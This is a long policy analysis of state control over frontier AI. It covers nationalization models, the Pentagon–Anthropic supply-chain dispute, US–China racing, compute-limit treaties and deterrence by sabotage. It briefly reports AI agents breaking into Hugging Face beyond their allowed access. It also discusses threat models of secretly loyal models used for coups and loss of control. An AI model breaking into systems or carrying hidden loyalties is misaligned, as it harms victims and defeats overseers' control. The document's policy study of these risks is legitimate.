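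They would also need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. But the technique, asking a model to fix the flaws in code, takes little skill and is easy to think of, so it might score high on the other two. Officials and Anthropic could agree on all four scores and still disagree about withdrawing Fable 5, unless the law also specified which scores justified a withdrawal.

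## State ownership and direction of AI development

In June 2026 the government decided who could use two Anthropic models, but Anthropic still owned them and chose what to train next. Some people want the state to choose what to train as well. This is usually called nationalization, a term that covers at least four arrangements. Each would give officials a different kind of power over Larkfield's model, Tern.

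| Arrangement | Owner of Tern | What officials decide about training | What officials decide about release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single state project | The state, or a venture it controls | Whether to train Tern, and with what data and chips | Who may use it, if anyone |
| Equity stake | Larkfield, with the state as a shareholder | Whatever the state's votes or vetoes cover | The same |
| Soft nationalization | Larkfield | Security rules, staff clearances, perhaps permission for large runs | Which customers and uses come first, and which are off limits |
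| Public developer | Larkfield, while the state has its own model | Nothing about Tern, everything about the state's model | The same |

Equity stakes are the hardest form of state involvement to judge from the outside. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own 50% of large AI companies. The R Street Institute, which opposes the idea, cites reports that senior Trump officials have held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing.

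The state's control over a company depends on the rights attached to its shares as well as how many it owns. If the state owned half of Larkfield in non-voting shares, it would receive half the dividends but have no vote on decisions about Tern. A "golden share" is a single special share that gives its holder a veto over certain decisions. If the veto covered releases, it would work like a licence, but without published criteria for Larkfield to meet. The Trump administration has used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

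Owning a stake in Larkfield also gives the state a reason to regulate Tern leniently. Suppose Larkfield is worth $400 billion, the state owns half, and withdrawing Tern would cut the company's value by a tenth. An official who ordered the withdrawal would reduce the value of the state's stake by $20 billion.

### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a central project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and he thought it should. His argument runs roughly:

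1. AI far beyond human ability would decide which countries hold military power.
2. Private companies can't keep such a system's weights and methods from a determined foreign intelligence service.
3. Decisions about using it belong to an elected government with a chain of command, not to company executives.
4. Companies that race one another can't afford to slow down when the work becomes most dangerous.

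Therefore the government should bring the leading American efforts together under its command. (Aschenbrenner did not insist on outright state ownership, and thought defence contracts or a joint venture might do.)

An elected government can give orders to five companies as well as to one, so the third premise supports state command but not a merger. The case for putting everything in one place depends mostly on security and racing. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions both. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought is a research organisation.)

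Merging American companies into a single project would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. But rivalry gives companies a reason to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Something like this happened in July 2026, when Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. With a single project, there would have been no second developer to make that search. Forethought also thinks regulation could remove much of the harm from racing without a merger.

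A single national project would have fewer networks to defend and could use the government's best security, but it would also be a more tempting target. Some weaknesses also grow with size. A national project with 10,000 employees would have only one network, but more people who might leak a secret than three companies with 2,000 employees each. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't instead provide or require strong security at several companies, though it acknowledges having no special expertise here.

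Merging American AI development into one central project could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling America's chips might lengthen the lead, which would leave more time to pause later. But a central project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own efforts. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

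Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralising AI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would change its mind if, for example, only a central project could be made secure, or if regulators could not restrain racing companies. It also thinks that whether either arrangement is done well matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, and it makes the choice between them less important than it looks, because both need a competent government to go well, and officials who can't regulate five companies are unlikely to run a superintelligence project well.

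One compromise would limit the state to pre-training and safety testing. The project would train the basic version of Tern, then give Larkfield and its rivals models close to its best, which they would adapt and use to compete for customers. Forethought suggests this compromise but has not seen a plan robust enough to be reassuring. The project's leaders might ignore the limits once it held enormous power.

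High costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily only one. If developing a frontier model costs $50 billion and customers pay a total of $120 billion for such models, two developers can split the market evenly and each make a $10 billion profit. This is a counterexample to some supporters' argument that the debate is moot because rising costs will leave only one developer anyway.

### Control by degrees

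Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) predicts that the US government will increase its control step by step and take over companies only as a last resort. Buying out the industry would be ruinously expensive and would provoke fierce legal resistance. The chip maker Nvidia alone was worth $3 trillion when they wrote. Anthropic has since become worth more than $1 trillion, after listing on the Nasdaq in November 2026. (A government that believed a catastrophe was close might not let the price stop it.)

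Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of measures, each ranging from mild to severe, without recommending any. The table compares six of them with what the US government did in 2025 and 2026.

| Area of control | Precedent that Cheng and Katzke cite | US record in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors who work permanently at nuclear plants | Voluntary tests before release |
| Management | Government-appointed directors at two mortgage giants in 2008 | A voluntary accord under which companies set up their own board committees |
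| Development | A moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous | President Trump revoked the duty to report large training runs |
| Customers | Export licences for weapons | The June order against two Anthropic models |
| Permitted uses | The EU's list of banned AI practices | The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its own limits |
| Ownership | The rescue of General Motors in 2009 | Stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel, and reported talks with AI companies |

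Officials gained influence without taking over a developer, as Cheng and Katzke expected. But government control shrank in January 2025 and then jumped in June 2026, rather than growing steadily. Their account fits worst on permitted uses. They listed state restrictions on how people use AI, but in this case a company wanted restrictions and the state wanted them removed.

The theory is also hard to refute because its list is so long that almost anything a government does to an AI company will match one of the thirteen sets. No crisis has yet tested the bolder claim that full state ownership will come last, if at all.

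The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* forecasts three stages before outright takeover becomes a serious option. Officials first learn what companies are doing, then require permission for some training and releases, and finally draw the companies into classified work with government priority. In practice, government involvement has not followed this order neatly. American defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude in 2024, before the government had any settled way of reviewing a release.

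Chinese officials direct AI companies largely without owning them, through Party channels, model registration, state contracts and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that an outright takeover could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who make the best Chinese companies useful to the state. If so, ownership would add little to Beijing's existing control and might leave the state with worse models.

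### When the state is the danger

Most arguments for state control assume that officials will use it to protect the public. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what happens if some of them use it to seize power. The core of the argument is:

1. People who seize power illegally, or try to keep it, need many others to cooperate, including soldiers, civil servants and engineers.
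2. Those others can refuse, resign or warn the public.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do their work instead.
4. Whoever controls the strongest systems can decide whom they obey.

Therefore a small group that controls the strongest systems could take power with far less resistance than any group before it.

The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 13%. If AI systems take over most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%.

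Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of government could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys the leader personally. Someone at an AI developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that otherwise behaves normally, and the military might then adopt it. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking or weapons design.

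A single state project would make all three easier. Forethought points out that no rival developer would have similar systems, fewer independent experts could search the project's models for a secret loyalty, and the project would be closer to the president. The project would also have no commercial reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society would fall further behind.

The third premise is a forecast. In August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks under human oversight, which is far less than replacing an army would require. The fourth premise assumes that people can make a very capable system reliably loyal to someone. If they can't, the plotters might fail, but the country would have powerful systems that nobody controls.

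Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outside auditors search models for secret loyalties, secure their systems so that no executive can alter a model unnoticed, and share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. They say governments should require military AI to obey the law rather than any one person, buy it from several suppliers, and never let one official command enough of it to stage a coup. They also advise governments to avoid a central AI project unless other risks make it necessary, and to design any such project from the start to resist a takeover.

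Such rules are hard to enforce against the people who run the state. A president who controlled the only project might order its staff to remove a safeguard. If there were five private developers instead, he would need to persuade or coerce all five, or find one willing to help.

Supporters of state control can reply that companies concentrate power too. If Larkfield were far ahead of its rivals, its chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in Tern, and voters could not remove him. A government at least has courts, a legislature and elections. Davidson and colleagues also count company heads among the possible plotters, so their argument supports dividing control over the strongest systems, whoever owns them.

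Dividing AI development among several companies may even require more state authority over them. To stop one developer from pulling far ahead, Forethought suggests outside oversight of how the leading developer trains and uses its models, and requiring it to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The government could also make the leading developer sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

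### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are among the abilities a would-be autocrat would most want, because surveillance finds opponents and autonomous weapons reduce the need for soldiers, who might refuse orders. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about these two uses. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute.

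Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's version of Claude had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two because it believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. The restrictions were only contractual, since Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

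On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier too dangerous for the military to depend on, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

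Two courts then reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's written justification was a four-page memo that officials produced after two of the three actions. Lin also saw the threats as contradictory, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a possible saboteur. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

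On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the California case defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person". The majority concluded that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The Pentagon had not followed the required procedure before the designation, but the majority treated this as harmless.

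Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern, not hostile intent. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after delivery.

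The majority's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. If unpredictability is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any AI supplier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could use the law against American companies whose terms conflict with what the government wants to do.

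Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider restrictions.

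Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute puts the government's case well. He argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but should not keep a private veto over lawful operations once it is part of military systems. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but they can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A switch would have ended the veto, so Thayer's argument justifies dropping Anthropic but not barring contractors from all business with it.

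Anthropic's refusal was a fairly weak safeguard against abuse of power. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers, which makes it harder for one of them to plant a secret loyalty in its AI but easier for the state to bypass one that refuses. Only Congress could set a limit that binds every supplier.

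Still, the refusal led to a public argument and two lawsuits, and forced the government to explain itself to judges. If a state project had built Claude, engineers might have objected or resigned, but there would have been no contract to dispute and probably no court record.

The dispute also shows how little the government can achieve by withholding its business from a rich company. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars. But *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November share sale at $81.3 billion, the most any company has ever raised by going public. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, which might have been more effective because it compels a company instead of just refusing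 to buy from it.

### A public developer beside private ones

The security technologist Bruce Schneier wants governments to build their own models and leave private developers in business. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), he argues that companies shape their models to serve their profits. A public model, built openly and with public input, would be available to everyone and set a standard that private products had to beat.

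*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), a paper from Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, argues that a government that relies on a few AI contractors is exposed to their prices, failures and conflicts of interest. The paper says the government should therefore have its own computing power, models and expert staff, and regulate the private companies somewhat like public utilities.

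The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports the argument for state-owned models, since a military with its own model would not need to negotiate a supplier's terms. But a supplier could then no longer check the military by refusing a request, so a state-owned model for military use would need legal limits that commanders could not waive. This is far less of a problem for a model that helps people fill in tax forms.

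However, a public developer does not control other developers. Larkfield could still train and release Tern as it liked, and a public model at the frontier would add another competitor to the race. Safety would benefit indirectly, since officials who had trained a large model would be much better at judging whether Larkfield's safety case made sense.

Gaining that experience would be expensive. OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2025 was about 900 times the yearly budget of the government's testing centre. A public model a year or two behind the leading models would cost far less and might be good enough for schools and government offices, but its builders would learn less about the newest dangers.

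R Street's objections to state ownership apply less strongly to a public model that has private competitors. R Street cites OECD reports that political interference and patronage are recurring problems in state-owned companies. It also quotes the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff, who fears that a government monopoly on advanced AI could distort what people are able to know. A public model with competitors would not be a monopoly, but a minister could still press its developers to slant its answers. Publishing the training data and the instructions that shape those answers would help outsiders notice. Publishing the weights as well would let them test the model themselves, but the state could then no longer withdraw it if it proved dangerous.

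## Control by one country while others compete

A government can make rules for companies that work or sell in its territory, but not for foreign companies that do neither. If Washington makes Larkfield wait before training its next model, a Chinese rival can carry on. Opponents of national control therefore object that it would only change who builds the most powerful systems. Their argument runs:

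1. Foreign rivals are close behind the leading country's companies.
2. They will not slow down just because the leader does.
3. Being overtaken would be worse than the risks that a slowdown avoids.

Therefore no country should slow its own companies.

The objection applies mainly to rules that slow developers down. Requiring Larkfield to guard Tern's weights may delay the company by a few weeks, but also makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing them.

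### How close the rivals are

WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Dario Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's estimate of an average lead of about seven months, based on release dates. It suggests adding two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

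How much a delay reduces this lead depends on whether it happens once or with every new model. The table shows how much of the American lead remains if each delay lasts 90 days.

| New models since the rule began | 6-month lead, one delay | 6-month lead, delay every time | 12-month lead, one delay | 12-month lead, delay every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 9 months |
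| 2 | 3 months | None | 9 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 3 months behind | 9 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 6 months behind | 9 months | None |

A single delay shortens the American lead by only three months, but a delay repeated with each generation eliminates a six-month lead after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. The table is based on the assumptions that American researchers achieve nothing during each wait and that Chinese companies keep the same pace whatever the Americans do. The second assumption is especially doubtful.

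### Whether less copying would slow them

Chinese companies gain a lot from being slightly behind. They can distil American models, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy last year's training data for much less than it first cost. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese companies catch up. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation closes about half of that gap. The evidence is thin, but the remaining lag is close to the one Epoch AI measured.

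If the estimate is right, Chinese progress would slow somewhat when American progress did, and a Chinese company that caught up would have nobody left to copy. The same figures can be used to estimate the effect of limiting American compute. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If a rule halved the compute that American companies used, they would have a one-time loss of roughly three months from their seven-month lead.

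Delaying releases would narrow the gap even less, because it would also delay the copying. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, the gap might not shrink at all. But the delay would not slow recursive self-improvement, since Larkfield could still use Tern for research during those months.

American companies are also trying to stop the copying directly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Even when a company hides its model's reasoning, rivals can still train on the code the model writes and the tools it uses. ChinaTalk describes a campaign by Alibaba that gathered 151 million exchanges and focused on software engineering and long tasks.

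### What China requires of its own companies

Beijing could also deliberately slow its companies. It already controls public release more strictly than Washington does, through the security assessment that its Interim Measures require for some public services. Under a 2024 technical standard for this assessment, developers should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, and their model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

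These rules do not address whether a model could break out of a test environment. A framework that Chinese regulators published in September 2025 does discuss loss of human control, but it is not legally binding.

The Interim Measures also require developers to use lawful training data and respect copyright and personal information. But they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese Larkfield could therefore train Tern and use it internally all summer without an assessment. The Measures set no limit on the size of a training run, but Belfield noted in 2024 that a draft for a Chinese AI law used training compute to single out models for extra scrutiny, and that China had promised to set up an AI safety institute.

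A Chinese company that wants to serve the Chinese public also has to satisfy officials, so American release rules would not handicap companies against an unregulated rival. The concern about an unregulated rival is more accurate for training.

Beijing accepts slower AI progress when it has other priorities. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for Nvidia's powerful H200 chips case by case, and Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million. But *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that Beijing indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. Beijing wanted to develop its own chip industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. If it had cared only about having the best model next year, it would probably have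 let Chinese companies buy the chips.

### Whether falling behind is the greater danger

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard finds it unclear which abilities the lead would consist of, how long it would last, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination, since factories, energy, minerals and allies matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that a country that built AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these would still control it.

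His last question is a serious problem for the race objection. Being first helps a country only if it can control what it has built. The objection is more convincing for AI that people can control, such as a hacking system that gives one army an advantage for six months.

As with training permits, whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends largely on how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose a slowdown makes a catastrophe 2 percentage points less likely and a Chinese lead 10 points more likely. The slowdown is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as the Chinese lead. Someone who fears human extinction will easily accept this trade-off, but someone who expects a costly wave of hacking may not.

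### Widening the lead

In remarks quoted by The National, Amodei says careful regulation at home combined with strong export controls would give the United States "the best of both worlds". American companies could then use part of their longer lead to work on safety. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

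Three bills in Congress would tighten these controls:

| Bill | What it targets | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines | Ban sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which use deep-ultraviolet light to print circuits, and restrict equipment, parts and repairs for named Chinese companies |
| AI Overwatch Act | Finished AI chips | Give Congress 30 days to review and possibly block an export licence, and forbid licences for chips more powerful than the H200 |
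| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Require security features that help show which country a chip is in |

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but this year's version is not yet law.

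The United States has a large lead to protect in AI compute. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimates that, as of October 2026, the United States has the equivalent of more than 30 million Nvidia H100 chips. China has about 1 million, and its companies can rent nearly as many again in Southeast Asia. But China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025. If it continues at that rate, it could approach or even match American AI chipmaking within a decade.

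The Dutch company ASML makes most of these machines, so the MATCH Act depends on allies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that American toolmakers are no longer allowed to service advanced machines in Chinese chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies still are. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says that allies would get 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they refused, Washington would extend its rules to foreign-made equipment that relies on American technology.

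A ban on machines might preserve the American advantage into the 2030s but would do little for a company that had to slow down in 2027. A ban on chips would work faster, but Nvidia says it has already stopped selling H200s to China, so the AI Overwatch Act would mainly prevent a later change of policy. As these articles describe them, none of the three bills would stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

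Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, warns that the controls could backfire. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The semiconductor industry also says the proposed security features are untested and may not be feasible.

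The satellite comparison is not very convincing for China, which turned down American chips even when it could have them. It fits the allies better, since Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could redesign their machines without American parts to escape American rules. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, reports that the European Union and the Dutch prime minister object to the bill. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which missiles and drones need.

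Another drawback of writing the controls into law is that they would be harder to trade away. No president could lift the MATCH Act's controls alone, which would also make them last longer. Access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for limits on training. Belfield has proposed a similar bargain for all countries, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states whose AI rules met international standards could import the most advanced chips.

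### A shared limit on training

If both countries accepted the same limit, neither would lose ground by observing it. Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement of this kind in 2025. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, summarises how it would work:

1. Countries ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
2. They move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
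3. Monitoring equipment checks that the chips are not doing forbidden training and guards against tampering.
4. Officials track the production of new chips to make sure that they go only to these data centres.
5. Countries restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on making general-purpose AI more capable or on training models across scattered sites.
6. Each country lets the others verify all of this.

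People could keep using existing models, so the equipment would have to distinguish training from ordinary use, ideally without exposing anyone's data. If a country didn't trust its rival's equipment, it could demand to see everything the chips were running. As a last resort, the rival could switch its chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm they were off.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations. At their rated speed, 1,000 of the older A100 chips would take about a year to perform that many. A country that hid 10,000 of them could break the limit in little more than a month, so the agreement needs a nearly complete count of chips.

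The limit on training compute needs the research restrictions because better algorithms reduce the compute required for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, developers could train it within the limit of 10²⁵ after about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast one.

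Policing research would probably be the most intrusive part of the agreement. Inspectors might regularly interview AI researchers about their work, which would be easier because few people can advance the frontier. The interviews would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves, or if a government ran a secret programme and refused to let inspectors in.

Military data centres would raise a similar problem. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. But inspectors could count missiles without learning much about what else the army was doing, whereas inspecting the chips in a military data centre might expose secret work.

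### Whether time is running out

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments are losing the ability to impose such a limit. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places. Companies publish research on training across scattered sites and are trying to automate AI research.

Creating a dangerous model would be the hardest change to reverse. A few chips can run such a model, its weights fit on an ordinary disk, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Once one existed, the agreement would have to control the use of AI as well as training, even on very small clusters.

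Barnett wants governments to prepare now because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. He recommends tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and making companies report dangerous AI abilities. None of these measures would halt development. The MATCH and Chip Security Acts would put some of them in place for a different reason, so people who want to win the AI race and people who want to stop it can support the same measures.

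However, the plan depends on Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model, which includes any model that could substantially help to develop another model that causes catastrophic harm. If Claude already meets this definition because of how much of Anthropic's research it does, a limit on training alone would come too late. Countries would then need the much wider controls on use that Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. His case for tracking chips is stronger than his case that the full agreement is still possible, because tracking would also help with weaker rules.

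### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rival states can restrain each other without agreeing on a limit. They argue:

1. If a state races to build superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state is in danger.
2. If it keeps control, it could dominate every other state.
3. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case.
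4. AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

Therefore no state will dare to make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from a secret cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear how they would escalate, allow some visibility into data centres, and build them far from cities.

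If the threat of sabotage worked as a deterrent, it would weaken the race objection, because a country could slow its companies without fearing that a rival would use the time to gain permanent dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues say the AI powers are already in this situation. But Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that fear of sabotage is not yet holding American companies back.

A nuclear attack is also much easier to recognise than a bid for AI dominance. A training run that produces superintelligence may look much like one that produces a better chatbot, so a rival could strike too late or attack a harmless project. Barnett doubts that leaders would commit themselves to using force, though he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably follow through.

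The threat must also be strong enough to outweigh a very large prize. If success is worth ten times what a project would lose through sabotage, the attempt is worthwhile even with a 90% chance of sabotage, because a 10% chance of winning 10 is worth more than a 90% chance of losing 1. If the project went ahead, the rival would have to carry out its threat. A cyberattack might destroy only the work Larkfield had done since it last saved Tern's weights. Bombing the data centre would do more lasting damage, but it could start a war between nuclear powers.

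A government that protected Larkfield's cluster against foreign spies would also protect it against foreign saboteurs. This form of deterrence therefore conflicts with requiring good security at AI companies, which is one of the most widely supported rules for training.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far not agreed to a shared limit. After President Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Officials from the two countries first held a dialogue on AI in 2024. Amodei welcomed the channel and wants further cooperation on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep its export controls.

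As announced, the channel and the dialogue do not limit training, require tests before release or let inspectors into either country's data centres. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, a call from US officials might have persuaded the Chinese government that it was an accident. But OpenAI did not learn that its own models were responsible until a week after the break-in ended, so US officials could not have explained it sooner.
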